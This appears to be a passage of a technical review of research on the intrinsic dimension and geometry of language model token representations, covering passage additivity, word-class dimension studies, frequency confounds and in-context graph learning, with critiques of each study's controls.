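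The BID is therefore not a literal count of free coordinates. Adding an exact copy of each passage to its end leaves the overlap between any two passages unchanged but doubles N, so the BID grows by 41% (a factor of √2). A literal count would not grow. For two halves of equal dimension, the BID of the joined passage can therefore be at most 29% below the sum of the halves' BIDs, compared with 50% for a literal count.

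The formula also implies that the BID can detect dependence between bits only through pairwise correlations, because the mean and spread of the overlaps depend only on individual bits and those correlations. If every bit is positive as often as negative, 1/s² equals the participation ratio (PR) of the bit strings, and the formula becomes BID ≈ √(N × PR). A data set made of many independent triples of bits, in which the third bit records whether the first two differ, would then have a BID close to N, although two thirds of its bits determine the rest. To the extent that the approximation holds, the BID is closer to a linear measure of dimension than its use on curved data suggests.

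### The fall and where it stops

For the text experiment, Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio took about 7,500 passages from WikiText and computed the dimension from the first tokens of each, gradually including more. At the last layer of Pythia-410m, the BID per bit fell as a power of the passage length T:

BID / N ∝ T^(−0.42).

If each new stretch of text were unrelated to the earlier ones, the BID per bit would stay constant and doubling the length would double the BID. If the BID per bit instead falls with length with an exponent of 0.42, doubling the length raises the BID by only 50%. The BID of a passage with two equally complex halves is then 25% lower than the sum of the halves' BIDs.

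They repeated the measurement with GRIDE and with the full correlation integral (FCI). FCI estimates intrinsic dimension by comparing the distances between all pairs of points with the distances between random points on a sphere.

| Estimator | Measured exponent | Growth in dimension when length doubles | Exponent if all added text were an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BID | 0.42 | 50% | 0.5 |
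| GRIDE | 0.70 | 23% | 1 |
| FCI | 0.89 | 8% | 1 |

The exponents are on different scales, and the BID and FCI results are much more consistent than they first appear. Appending copies leaves the GRIDE and FCI estimates unchanged, so the dimension per bit is inversely proportional to length, while the BID still grows with the square root of length. For random points on a sphere, the dimension is one over the squared spread of their overlaps, so the FCI exponent should be about twice the BID exponent. Twice 0.42 is 0.84, close to the measured 0.89.

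In the main test, Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio joined 150 tokens from one passage to 150 tokens from another. The BID per bit fell with length as before, but stopped falling at the boundary between the two passages. Additivity predicts this, since a joined passage should have twice the BID of a 150-token passage. It should also have about a third more than a continuous 300-token passage.

Additivity also implies that the BID per bit should rise just after the boundary, because the new tokens come from the start of a passage, where the dimension per bit is highest. If the power law holds for short stretches too, the BID per bit should peak at about 16% above its boundary value at around 180 tokens, then return to that value at 300. The size and position of this peak would test additivity more strictly than the end of the fall does.

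GRIDE did not show the boundary. With only 7,500 points in a very high-dimensional space, its estimate cannot rise much even when the true dimension doubles. Dividing this nearly constant estimate by a growing number of bits gives a value that falls whether or not the added text relates to the earlier text. GRIDE's exponent of 0.70 may therefore partly reflect the estimator's bias rather than dependence within the passages. This is a strong reason to use the BID for whole passages, despite the limits of its formula.

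Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio obtained similar results with OPT-350m, so the pattern is not limited to Pythia. But both models are very small by current standards, and no other group is known to have replicated the results.

### Whether the correlations are semantic

The experiment is good evidence that the BID responds to dependence between the two halves of a passage. It does not show whether that dependence comes from meaning, because joining passages from different sources changes the topic, vocabulary and style at once.

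The formula for the BID suggests that two passages that resemble each other at the start are likely to resemble each other almost as much later on. If the average overlap does not change with length, an exponent of 0.42 means that the spread of overlaps shrinks only as T^(−0.08). It would shrink as T^(−0.5) if the parts of a passage were unrelated. The slower rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 between the overlap of two passages in their first halves and their overlap in their second halves.

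A shared topic could cause such lasting resemblance, but so could a shared style, a similar set of common words or a similar layout. None of these requires the passages to contain meaningful sentences. If half of the passages were random lists of cooking terms and half were random lists of legal terms, two cooking lists would resemble each other throughout, so the BID per bit would fall with length. If each passage were instead joined from two lists chosen at random, the type of the first list would give no information about the type of the second, and the BID per bit would stop falling at the boundary.

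Joining passages also leaves most semantic relations intact. Within each stretch of 150 tokens, nearly all pronouns still have their referents and verbs still have their objects. The only relations the experiment removes are those that would have crossed the boundary, and it removes them together with everything else that a continuous text keeps constant. It does not test whether the BID responds to relations between particular tokens.

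Better controls would separate these explanations. Researchers could shuffle the words within each half. If the fall still stopped at the boundary, the effect would not require sentence meaning. They could also join passages from different articles on the same subject, or from the beginning and end of one long article. A smaller change at those boundaries would show that the BID responds to shared content, but only if the vocabulary were equally similar in each comparison.

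Later work by members of the same group separates meaning from syntax more carefully. For *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". They also paired sentences with paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the wording and often the structure.

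DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, processed the sentences. A score measured how well the nearest neighbours of the original sentences matched those of their partners, from zero for unrelated representations to one when all nearest neighbours coincide. For pairs that shared only syntax, joining the token representations end to end gave a score above 0.7 in every layer, while averaging them gave a lower score that stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, averaging gave a higher score than joining.

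This matters for passage-level ID because Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio also join token representations end to end. Joining them this way keeps each token's position, which preserves syntax well but makes the same meaning harder to detect when the word order differs. The later experiment joined only the last six tokens for syntax and the last three for paraphrases, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a 300-token passage. Still, its result makes it more likely that part of the dependence within passages is syntactic.

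The choice of layer raises a similar concern. Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio measured the exponents at the last layer of their models, but in DeepSeek-V3 the similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central layers and clearly lower again at the last layer. If Pythia behaves like DeepSeek-V3, the central layers would be a better place to look for correlations in meaning.

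Acevedo, Laio and Baroni also removed syntax or meaning from the representations. To isolate the syntax of a sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of word classes. To isolate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then removed the original vector's component along one of these averages. Removing the syntactic direction greatly reduced the similarity between sentences with the same structure. In most layers, this reduction was larger than the one from removing the direction of a different structure. Removing the syntactic direction also affected semantic similarity, but removing the semantic direction had no significant effect on syntactic similarity.

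A similar procedure could help interpret the joined passages. If the fall in BID still stopped at the boundary after the semantic direction was removed from both halves, something other than meaning would have to explain at least part of the effect. The semantic averages would need to come from translations of whole passages, and the removal would probably be incomplete.

### Meaning spread across many tokens

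Translation is another way to change the words while keeping the meaning. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text and images*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) took sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels and measured how well sentences in one language predicted their translations. Their measure, information imbalance, is close to zero for good prediction and close to one for no prediction.

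Prediction was best in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3. It was much better when the representation included many tokens instead of only the last one, and averaging the tokens worked better than joining them. When the researchers paired sentences with the wrong translations, the information imbalance was close to one at every layer. They conclude that semantic information is spread across many tokens.

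Matching sentences with their translations provides better evidence of meaning than the joined passages do, because a sentence and its translation have few words in common. But translations usually keep the names of characters and places, which may help to match sentences from the same novel. The result supports using several tokens to represent a text, but it doesn't establish that the dimension of those representations measures meaning.

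Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues also measured how well the last token of a sentence predicted a token at a given distance before it. In the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, the last token gave no information, on average, about a token roughly five places earlier. In deeper layers it gave information about more distant tokens, most strongly between about 60% and 90% of the way through the model. In these layers, the last token predicted earlier tokens better in DeepSeek-V3 than in the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and better for English than for Italian.

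This analysis compares individual token positions, but each point comes from a different sentence. If sentences with similar last tokens also have similar tokens ten places earlier, prediction is good at a distance of ten. This could happen because both tokens contain information about the sentence's topic, even if no grammatical or referential link connects them. The measurement gives the average dependence at each distance, not the links within any one sentence.

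### Why the result does not transfer to a single prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues cite the correlations within passages to support their reading of prompt-level intrinsic dimension. The correlations would not support that reading even if they were entirely semantic, because joining texts has a different effect on a token cloud.

If 7,500 first halves and 7,500 unrelated second halves each have a dimension of ten, the joined passages have a dimension of 20. Joining two texts into one prompt, however, adds points to the token cloud instead of coordinates. Two token clouds with a dimension of ten therefore combine into a cloud with a dimension of about ten, just as two sheets of paper in the same room are still two-dimensional. Attention between the two texts may move the tokens, but the dimensions need not add.

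| | Joining two passages | Joining two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What increases | Coordinates of each point | Number of points |
| Dimension if the parts are unrelated | Sum of the two | About the larger of the two |
| Dimension if the second part is a copy of the first | That of one part | That of one part |

The last two rows describe ideal intrinsic dimension, and the last also ignores any changes that attention makes to the copied tokens. Unrelated text and copied text give very different results for passages, so a low dimension can be evidence of dependence there, but they can give the same result for a single prompt. The dimension of a prompt isn't expected to equal the sum of its parts' dimensions even when the parts are unrelated, so additivity can't be used to measure dependence between them.

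Passage-level ID can also change while prompt-level ID stays the same. A set of 7,500 copies of one article, with a few words changed in each, has a low passage-level ID because the copies differ in very few ways. Each copy's token cloud still has almost the same dimension as the original article's. Replacing the copies with 7,500 different articles would greatly raise the passage-level ID but need not change the typical prompt-level ID.

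Prompt-level ID may still respond to a change of source, but researchers would have to measure the effect directly. They could join 512 tokens from each of two texts into one prompt and compare its ID with that of continuous prompts of the same length. The two kinds of prompt would need to match in genre, vocabulary range and average surprisal. A higher ID for the joined prompts would be evidence for the weak reading. Additivity could not account for the difference, so the explanation would have to involve how the model changes the positions of tokens when the context changes.

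## Grammatical classes within one document

Vallisa and colleagues estimate the dimension separately for each part of speech and follow each class through the layers of a model, because the dimension of the whole token cloud doesn't show what each kind of token contributes. They wanted to know whether content words, such as nouns and verbs, behave differently from function words, such as "the" and "of", which have little meaning of their own and mostly show how other words fit together.

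### The dimension around one class of words

They adapt ABIDE, which estimates the dimension from the share of neighbours in an outer ball that also lie in a smaller inner one. The likelihood of these counts is a product with one factor per token. Keeping only the factors for a set G of tokens, such as the determiners ("the", "a", "this"), gives

L_G(d) = Π C(k_B,ᵢ, k_A,ᵢ) (τᵈ)^(k_A,ᵢ) (1 − τᵈ)^(k_B,ᵢ − k_A,ᵢ), with the product over the tokens i in G.

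As before, k_B,ᵢ and k_A,ᵢ are the neighbour counts in the outer and inner balls, and τ is the ratio of the inner to the outer radius. Maximising this likelihood over d gives the usual ABIDE estimate, with the counts summed only over G.

The neighbours can belong to any class, because the probability τᵈ is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, which doesn't depend on a neighbour's part of speech. Suppose τ is 0.85. If the outer balls around a document's determiners contain 1,500 neighbours in total and the inner balls contain 450, the estimate for determiners is log(450/1,500) / log 0.85, or 7.4. If the counts for nouns are 3,000 and 600, the estimate for nouns is 9.9.

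The estimate for determiners measures the dimension of the document's whole token cloud near the determiners, not the dimension of the determiners as a set. If every determiner lay along a single line through a ten-dimensional cloud of other tokens, the estimate would be about ten, even though the determiners themselves varied in only one way. Vallisa and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that context can change the words of a class in only a few ways. That interpretation depends on the dimension of the class itself, so it doesn't follow from the estimate.

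The method also has a small inconsistency. ABIDE chooses the size of each ball using a dimension estimated from the whole document. If the classes really have different dimensions, that shared value is wrong for most of them.

### Information imbalance

Tokens can have completely different neighbours in two layers even when the dimension is the same, so Vallisa and colleagues also measure how neighbours change between layers. They use information imbalance, which *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues, 2021) introduced to compare two ways of measuring distance between the same points. As before, the score is the average rank in layer B of each token's nearest neighbour in layer A, divided by N/2. Here the N points are the tokens of one document, and the average covers only the tokens in one grammatical class.

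For example, the class could be "the" and "it" in the sentence "Anna dropped the glass and it broke". The positions in the table are invented.

| Token | Nearest neighbour in layer 10 | Neighbours in layer 1, nearest first | Rank in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | glass | it, and, Anna, glass, dropped, broke | 4 |
| it | glass | the, glass, and, broke, Anna, dropped | 2 |

Dividing the average rank, 3, by N/2, 3.5, gives an imbalance of 0.86 from layer 10 to layer 1. If both tokens had kept their layer-1 neighbours, the average rank would be 1 and the imbalance would be 1/3.5, or 0.29, the lowest possible value for seven tokens.

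The measure is asymmetric. Two towns that are close together on a map must have similar longitudes, but two towns with similar longitudes can be far apart. The imbalance is therefore low from map position to longitude and high in the other direction. Glielmo and colleagues use this asymmetry to tell which of two distance measures contains more information.

Vallisa and colleagues search for neighbours among all the tokens, so they can detect a determiner that moves away from the other determiners and towards a noun. They interpret a rise in the imbalance as a move towards new neighbours, "presumably the constituents they enter into a grammatical relation with". But the imbalance does not show which tokens the new neighbours are. In the example, if "the" had moved next to "dropped" instead of "glass", the imbalance would have been 1.0, a larger rise than the correct attachment produced.

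### How the classes change across layers

Vallisa and colleagues took 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words from Pile-10k, a sample of the Pile. The documents averaged 1,218 word representations each. The researchers used a program to tag parts of speech, kept the eight most frequent classes, which cover 83% of the tagged words, and averaged each class's results over documents. Two of the four models are encoders, in which every token can attend to the whole text, and the other two are decoders, which use causal attention.

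| Model | Type | Changes in dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Encoder | Function words reach a broad plateau in the middle layers before content words peak; determiners fall sharply at layer 16 |
| BigBird-RoBERTa-large | Encoder | Determiners, pronouns and proper nouns decline over the first half, then join a shared peak at layer 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Decoder | Function words, verbs and adverbs peak at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13; nouns and adjectives peak later |
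| Llama-3.2-3B | Decoder | Prepositions peak at layer 4; pronouns, adverbs and determiners at layer 9; all classes at layer 15; pronouns and determiners again at layer 19 |

Vallisa and colleagues' main conclusion is that the intrinsic dimension of function words expands earlier and contracts sooner than that of content words. ModernBERT fits this pattern best. In Gemma, verbs and adverbs are content words but peak together with the function words. In Llama, pronouns and determiners peak last, when they should already have contracted. In BigBird, the dimension of determiners and pronouns declines when it should be expanding, which Vallisa and colleagues attribute to the model's different training. The timing does seem to differ between classes, but the differences vary by model and don't always separate function words from content words. In all four models, the differences in dimension between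 classes shrink in the last layers.

Encoders and decoders differ more clearly in how neighbours change. In the encoders, the neighbours of function words remain the best predictors of the first layer's neighbours, but in the decoders they become the worst predictors in the intermediate layers. Vallisa and colleagues attribute this to access to context. An encoder's attention lets "the" use information from "glass" from the start, whereas a decoder can relate the two only once it has processed the noun, which comes later in the text.

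This explanation is hard to accept for the determiner's own vector, because causal attention prevents "the" from receiving information from "glass" at any layer. The vector's neighbours could still change, either because the vector for "glass" can incorporate information from "the" and move closer to it, or because the vector for "the" comes to represent a prediction of the next word.

Vallisa and colleagues correlate dimension with neighbourhood change across layers for each class and report that the correlations are often significant. They compare each layer with the last layer in encoders and with the first in decoders, partly because the encoders' imbalance with the first layer reaches its limit almost immediately and then hardly varies. That reason is sensible, but it means that the shape of the curves influenced the choice of comparison. Each model also has fewer than 30 layers, and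 neighbouring layers are similar, so two smooth curves can easily correlate. The results show that the two quantities often change together, but not that neighbourhood change explains the dimension.

### Recognising word class from geometry

In a separate experiment, Vallisa and colleagues tested whether geometry alone is enough to tell function words from content words. They sampled 10,000 tokens from documents of 500 to 1,000 words and described each token by its local dimension and neighbour ranks at every layer. They used the Levina–Bickel estimator for local dimension because the ABIDE version gives one value per class. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the tokens, tested it on the rest, and repeated the procedure 20 times. They left out proper nouns, which are an open class like other nouns but behaved differently in the main analysis.

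| Features | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension and neighbour ranks, all four models | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| Dimension only, all four models | 0.850 | 0.793 |
| Neighbour ranks only, all four models | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| Shuffled features, all four models | 0.593 | 0.389 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted function words that are correct with the share of actual function words that the classifier finds. The study's text gives 0.878 as the F1 score, but its results table lists that figure as the accuracy. With features from one model at a time, accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.81. When the classifier chose among seven parts of speech, F1 was 0.540 with all the features and 0.167 with shuffled features.

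The shuffled control is a poor baseline for two reasons. The reported scores imply that about 37% of the tokens were function words, so always answering "content word" would be right about 63% of the time, more often than the control. The shuffled features also kept some information. With them, the ModernBERT classifier scored a random function word above a random content word 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Vallisa and colleagues describe the control as permuting each token's features. If they reordered the values within each token, its average dimension would stay the same and only the order of the layers would be lost. Still, 0.878 is a large improvement over the 63% baseline.

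Vallisa and colleagues conclude that geometry encodes grammatical role "independently of lexical identity". But geometry may indicate which word a token is, or at least how common it is, even though the classifier does not receive the words. The same few function words recur throughout the sample, so most of those in the test set probably appeared in training. Training on some function words and testing on others would be a better check.

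### Word frequency

Neither the curves nor the classifier controls for word frequency. A document of 1,200 words may contain "the" 60 times but most nouns only once or twice, so a difference between determiners and nouns could reflect only how often the words are repeated. Vallisa and colleagues don't report a simple baseline classifier that uses only the number of times each word occurs in its document.

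In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) collected 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition, and estimated the dimension of each set from the final words' vectors in Qwen3-8B. In these natural samples, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the nouns included more than 2,600 different words and the prepositions only about 43. When Osman and colleagues limited both classes to 25 words, with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

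The reversal comes from which points count as neighbours. In early and middle layers, almost all the nearest neighbours of a word are other occurrences of the same word. If a sample has N points and n different words, each word has N/n occurrences. With neighbourhoods smaller than N/n, the estimator measures how one word varies between contexts. With much larger neighbourhoods, it measures how different words are arranged. Since GRIDE uses neighbours k/2 and k, the change begins when k reaches N/n and is complete when k/2 reaches N/n.

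For 10,000 points and a k of 128, the change begins at 78 different words. The natural noun sample had about four occurrences per word, so its estimate described the arrangement of nouns. The preposition sample averaged more than 230 occurrences per word, so its estimate mostly described variation within single prepositions. In the matched samples, both estimates describe variation within words, and on that measure prepositions vary in more ways than nouns. Osman and colleagues found the change at the predicted point in eight models, with a second estimator and with mixed parts of speech.

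Their samples contain one point per passage, and the formula assumes that every word is equally common. It doesn't apply exactly to a single document, where ABIDE also adjusts the size of each neighbourhood. The same problem could still arise there, because the neighbours of "the" may be mainly other copies of "the", while the neighbours of a rare noun must be other words. Osman and colleagues also found that copies of a word mix more with other words in the late layers. This mixing, rather than grammatical relations, could explain why the classes in the study by Vallisa and colleagues become more alike towards the end. It can also create a false second peak in dimension, so the late peak for pronouns and determiners in Llama needs checking.

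Other work finds word class equally hard to separate from vocabulary. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders represent closed classes, such as determiners, with fewer active directions than open ones, and that this compactness varies with the number of different words in the class. Kuo (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, studied word vectors that don't depend on context and found that nouns needed more dimensions than verbs only among frequent words.

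### Topic information in function words

Vallisa and colleagues also tested whether function words take on meaning from their context. Claude Opus 4.8 assigned each of 928 medical abstracts from Pile-10k to one of 15 specialties, such as oncology or neurology, and a clinician checked the labels. For each layer of the two encoders, the researchers averaged the vectors of an abstract's content words and, separately, those of its determiners, pronouns and prepositions. A classifier then predicted the specialty from each average.

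Content words predicted the specialty well from the earliest layers, as expected of words like "tumour". Function words predicted it much less well at first. Both classes improved at around layer 19, but function words improved much more steeply and ended up almost as informative as content words. In ModernBERT, the gap closed as the neighbours of determiners changed. Each class predicted the specialty best in the layers where its dimension was lowest, and this was clearest for function words. The study's main text describes these as the layers where grammatical role is easiest to decode, but the classifier predicted medical specialty.

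This is good evidence that function words pick up information about the topic. Vallisa and colleagues also suggest that a function word acquires meaning by attaching to the phrase it governs. In an encoder, however, every "the" can receive information from every word in the abstract. If attention gave all tokens the same summary of the topic, the average over function words would predict the specialty even if determiners had no special connection to their nouns. Averaging the vectors of commas and full stops would be a useful control. If punctuation became just as informative, attachment to a phrase would not be needed to explain the result.

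### Local dimension token by token

A few other studies estimate dimension around individual tokens without sorting them by class. *Less is More* (2025) applies TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 60,000 token representations taken from a whole dataset. The values vary widely between tokens. Training RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues lowered the average local dimension by 1.19 standard deviations on similar dialogues, but changed it by only about 0.1 standard deviations on Wikipedia and Reddit text. A token's local dimension therefore depends partly on how familiar the model is with that kind of text. Because the neighbours come from thousands of texts, these values do not describe the relations within any single text.

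Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, link dimension to meaning more directly. They examined the vectors that models assign to tokens before any context, and counted the PCA directions needed to explain 95% of the variance among each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, "police" had a dimension of 577 and neighbours such as "cops" and "NYPD", while the fragment "oit" had a dimension of 635 and neighbours with no obvious connection. Random vectors averaged 605. Lee and colleagues conclude that tokens with lower dimensions often have neighbours with related meanings.

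They judged this by reading lists of neighbours, and their examples include exceptions. "Pharma" has neighbours such as "Drug" and "Doctors" but a dimension of 613, above the random average. The link between "police" and "cops" also comes from the list of neighbours, since any token could have a dimension of 577.

### Word class and grammatical attachment

Vallisa and colleagues measured how geometry varies with word class. The idea that function words attach to particular head words, as "the" does to "glass", is an inference from changes in dimension and neighbours. The researchers had no labels for grammatical dependencies or semantic relations, so they could not check whether a determiner's new neighbour was the noun it belongs to.

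In *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026) used a collection of sentences with labelled dependencies to group words by how many dependents they have and how far away their heads are. In BERT and GPT-2, predicates with several dependents occupied higher-dimensional regions than short function words and modifiers that come before their heads. These groups reflect a word's place in a sentence, not which particular words it is related to. For example, "dropped" has two dependents in both "Anna dropped a glass" and "Anna dropped a hint", so the grouping does not distinguish between them.

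*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares, among other constructions, sentences where a phrase could attach to two different words, as in "Anna saw the man with the telescope", with sentences where only one attachment is possible. The more complex constructions, including the ambiguous ones, had a higher intrinsic dimension in six models. This is evidence that dimension responds to a property of grammatical relations, but it does not show whether a model attached "with the telescope" to "saw" or to "man".

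Researchers could test this directly with existing data that label dependencies, by recording how highly each word's head ranks among its nearest neighbours at every layer. The head would need to rank above other words of the same class and frequency at the same distance in the text, because nearby words share context even when grammar does not link them. A positive result would come from neighbour ranks, which identify pairs of tokens, so researchers would still have to show that the intrinsic dimension adds information. Probing studies already test labelled pairs of this kind.

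## Relations defined only inside the prompt

In ordinary text, the token representations of "glass" and "broke" may be close together because a sentence in the prompt links them, or because the model learned during training that glass breaks. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by inventing word relations that exist only inside a prompt. They knew each relation in advance, so they could check whether the geometry of the representations matched those relations.

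### Words on a grid

The experiment uses a graph, a set of points called nodes with links between some of them. Park and colleagues assign a familiar word to each node at random. For example, a two-by-two grid might have "apple" and "sand" in the top row and "car" and "math" below them. Each word is linked to its two neighbours but not to the word diagonally opposite. A program starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, which might produce the prompt "apple sand math sand apple car". The model receives only this list and has to predict the next word.

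The main grid had 16 words in four rows of four. Park and colleagues also used hexagonal grids and rings. For rings, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.2 1B, two Gemma 2 models and an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

For each word, the researchers averaged its token representations at one layer over the latest 50 tokens of the prompt, and plotted the words along the first two PCA directions of these averages. As the prompt grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words side by side. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by about layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

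The program placed the words at random, so their usual meanings cannot explain this arrangement. The experiment is therefore the best evidence so far that geometry within a prompt can reflect relations defined only in that prompt.

However, usual meanings can still dominate the plot. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two PCA directions showed the calendar order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order.

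### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues measured how well the representations fit the graph with the *Dirichlet energy*,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is one if words i and j are neighbours and zero otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors.

Suppose the averages for the two-by-two grid lie at the corners of a unit square, in the same arrangement as the grid. The four links each have a squared length of one, and the sum counts each link twice, so the energy is 8. If "sand" and "math" swap vectors, two of the links become diagonals with a squared length of two, and the energy rises to 12. The set of points, and therefore its ID, stays the same. Dirichlet energy can detect the swap only because the researcher supplies the word labels and the list of links.

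The energy would also be zero if all the words had the same vector. To rule this out, Park and colleagues repeated the measurement after centring the vectors and dividing them by their standard deviation. The results were similar but noisier.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to valid next words. Larger grids needed more context before the rapid rise began.

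Park and colleagues also proved that if the averages minimise the energy without collapsing, the first two PCA directions match the graph's *spectral embedding*, a standard way to draw a graph from its links alone. The resemblance in the plots also shows up in the measurements, where the directions had a cosine similarity with this embedding of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal grid.

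To test whether these positions affect predictions, they shifted the last token's representation along the leading PCA directions to match the average for a different word. They then checked how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word.

| Change to the representation | Ring | Square grid | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
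| First two PCA directions | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three PCA directions | 77% | 68% | 42% |

The positions clearly influence the output. But moving a vector towards the average for "math" may just make later layers treat the token as "math", so the effect could occur even if the model doesn't use a map of the graph.

The experiment is also more about words than tokens. Averaging merges all occurrences of "apple", so the plot can show that "apple" and "sand" are neighbours in the graph, but not which "apple" relates to which "sand". Being neighbours only means that the two words may follow each other, which is a much simpler relation than the link between a pronoun and its referent.

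### Copying or learning the graph

Park and colleagues suggest that the model predicts valid words by inferring the graph's structure. A model could also succeed by copying, because if "sand" followed "apple" earlier in the prompt, "sand" is a valid prediction whenever "apple" appears again.

They tested this explanation with the formula 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, which gives the chance that a given word has already appeared among l random draws from n words. If the model could copy perfectly after seeing a word once, its accuracy would follow this curve. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, and did not follow this curve or a similar one for words seen twice.

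This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but not copying that becomes more reliable with repetition. On hexagonal grids, Llama's accuracy was generally below the curves, as would be expected from imperfect copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the grid task, treats its own reference for copying as a sign of when copying becomes possible, not as an upper limit on learning.

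*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) makes a more direct case for copying. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to each token. Induction heads then find the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which lets the model predict them again.

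Arditi switched off attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B during the 16-word grid task. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads, and to 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid disappeared from the PCA plot without the previous-token heads but remained visible without the induction heads, so a visible grid is not enough for accurate prediction.

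To explain the grid itself, Arditi gave each word a random vector eᵢ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σⱼ eⱼ, with j running over the set N(i) of word i's neighbours.

PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it. Mixing strengthens patterns that vary smoothly across the graph and weakens patterns that alternate. If all words have the same value along some direction, adding the neighbours' average doubles that value. If the values alternate between +1 and −1 like the colours of a chessboard, adding the average cancels each word's value exactly. Previous-token heads do something similar when the prompt is a random walk, because the preceding word is always a neighbour.

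This toy model leaves out how real attention heads transform the information they pass on. Arditi acknowledges that it also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller theory. They assume that attention goes to a mixture of the same word, its neighbours, all words and the first token, and report that these four patterns cover more than 70% of attention connections in real models. Under this assumption, the occurrences of each word gather around a common vector as the prompt grows, and these common vectors come to vary smoothly across the graph over successive layers. This process lowers the energy, so the model doesn't need to search for a low-energy arrangement. The theory doesn't explain how a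 model comes to attend to neighbours.

Simple copying is a weaker explanation for an experiment in Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They assigned four words with similar meanings to each node of a 16-node grid, and the prompt showed one of the four at random on each visit. They left certain pairs of words from neighbouring nodes out of the prompt. Gemma 2 27B still favoured the correct words over non-neighbours, though less strongly than for pairs that could appear in the prompt. Copying exact word pairs cannot produce this result. But because the words at each node have similar ordinary meanings, a model could succeed by copying from similar words without learning the whole grid.

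In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that models both copy transitions and infer structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the PCA plots. They interpret this as two separate structures in perpendicular directions, whereas copying would have produced a single blend. However, PCA directions are always perpendicular, and they leave measuring the angles between the two structures to future work. In their ring experiment, a normalised Dirichlet energy rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better fit should have lowered it.

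They also transplanted the last token's late-layer representation from a prompt based on one graph into a prompt based on the other. The predictions shifted almost completely to the first graph, even for links that never appeared in the second prompt. This shows that the representation influences the output. But the first prompt probably contained those links, so the model could have copied them before the transplant.

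Neighbour mixing therefore explains much of the visible arrangement, and induction explains much of the accuracy. The withheld pairs are the best evidence that models do more than copy exact transitions.

### Whether models use the arrangement

A model can represent relations that it doesn't use in a later task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the graph-like geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when a user's message contained the walk and they had to answer in a separate reply, although the representations fitted the graph about equally well in both cases.

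In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it in the grid, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on the 16-word grid was about 40%, but some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule cannot explain all the errors. The words also fitted the graph less well in the rule examples than in the walk.

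Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert", meaning that the model does not use them in the new task. This is consistent with the experiment in which Park and colleagues moved representations, because that experiment tested the immediate next word. A researcher may therefore be able to read a relation from the geometry even when the model cannot apply it a few tokens later.

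Models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models tested were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly. These models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

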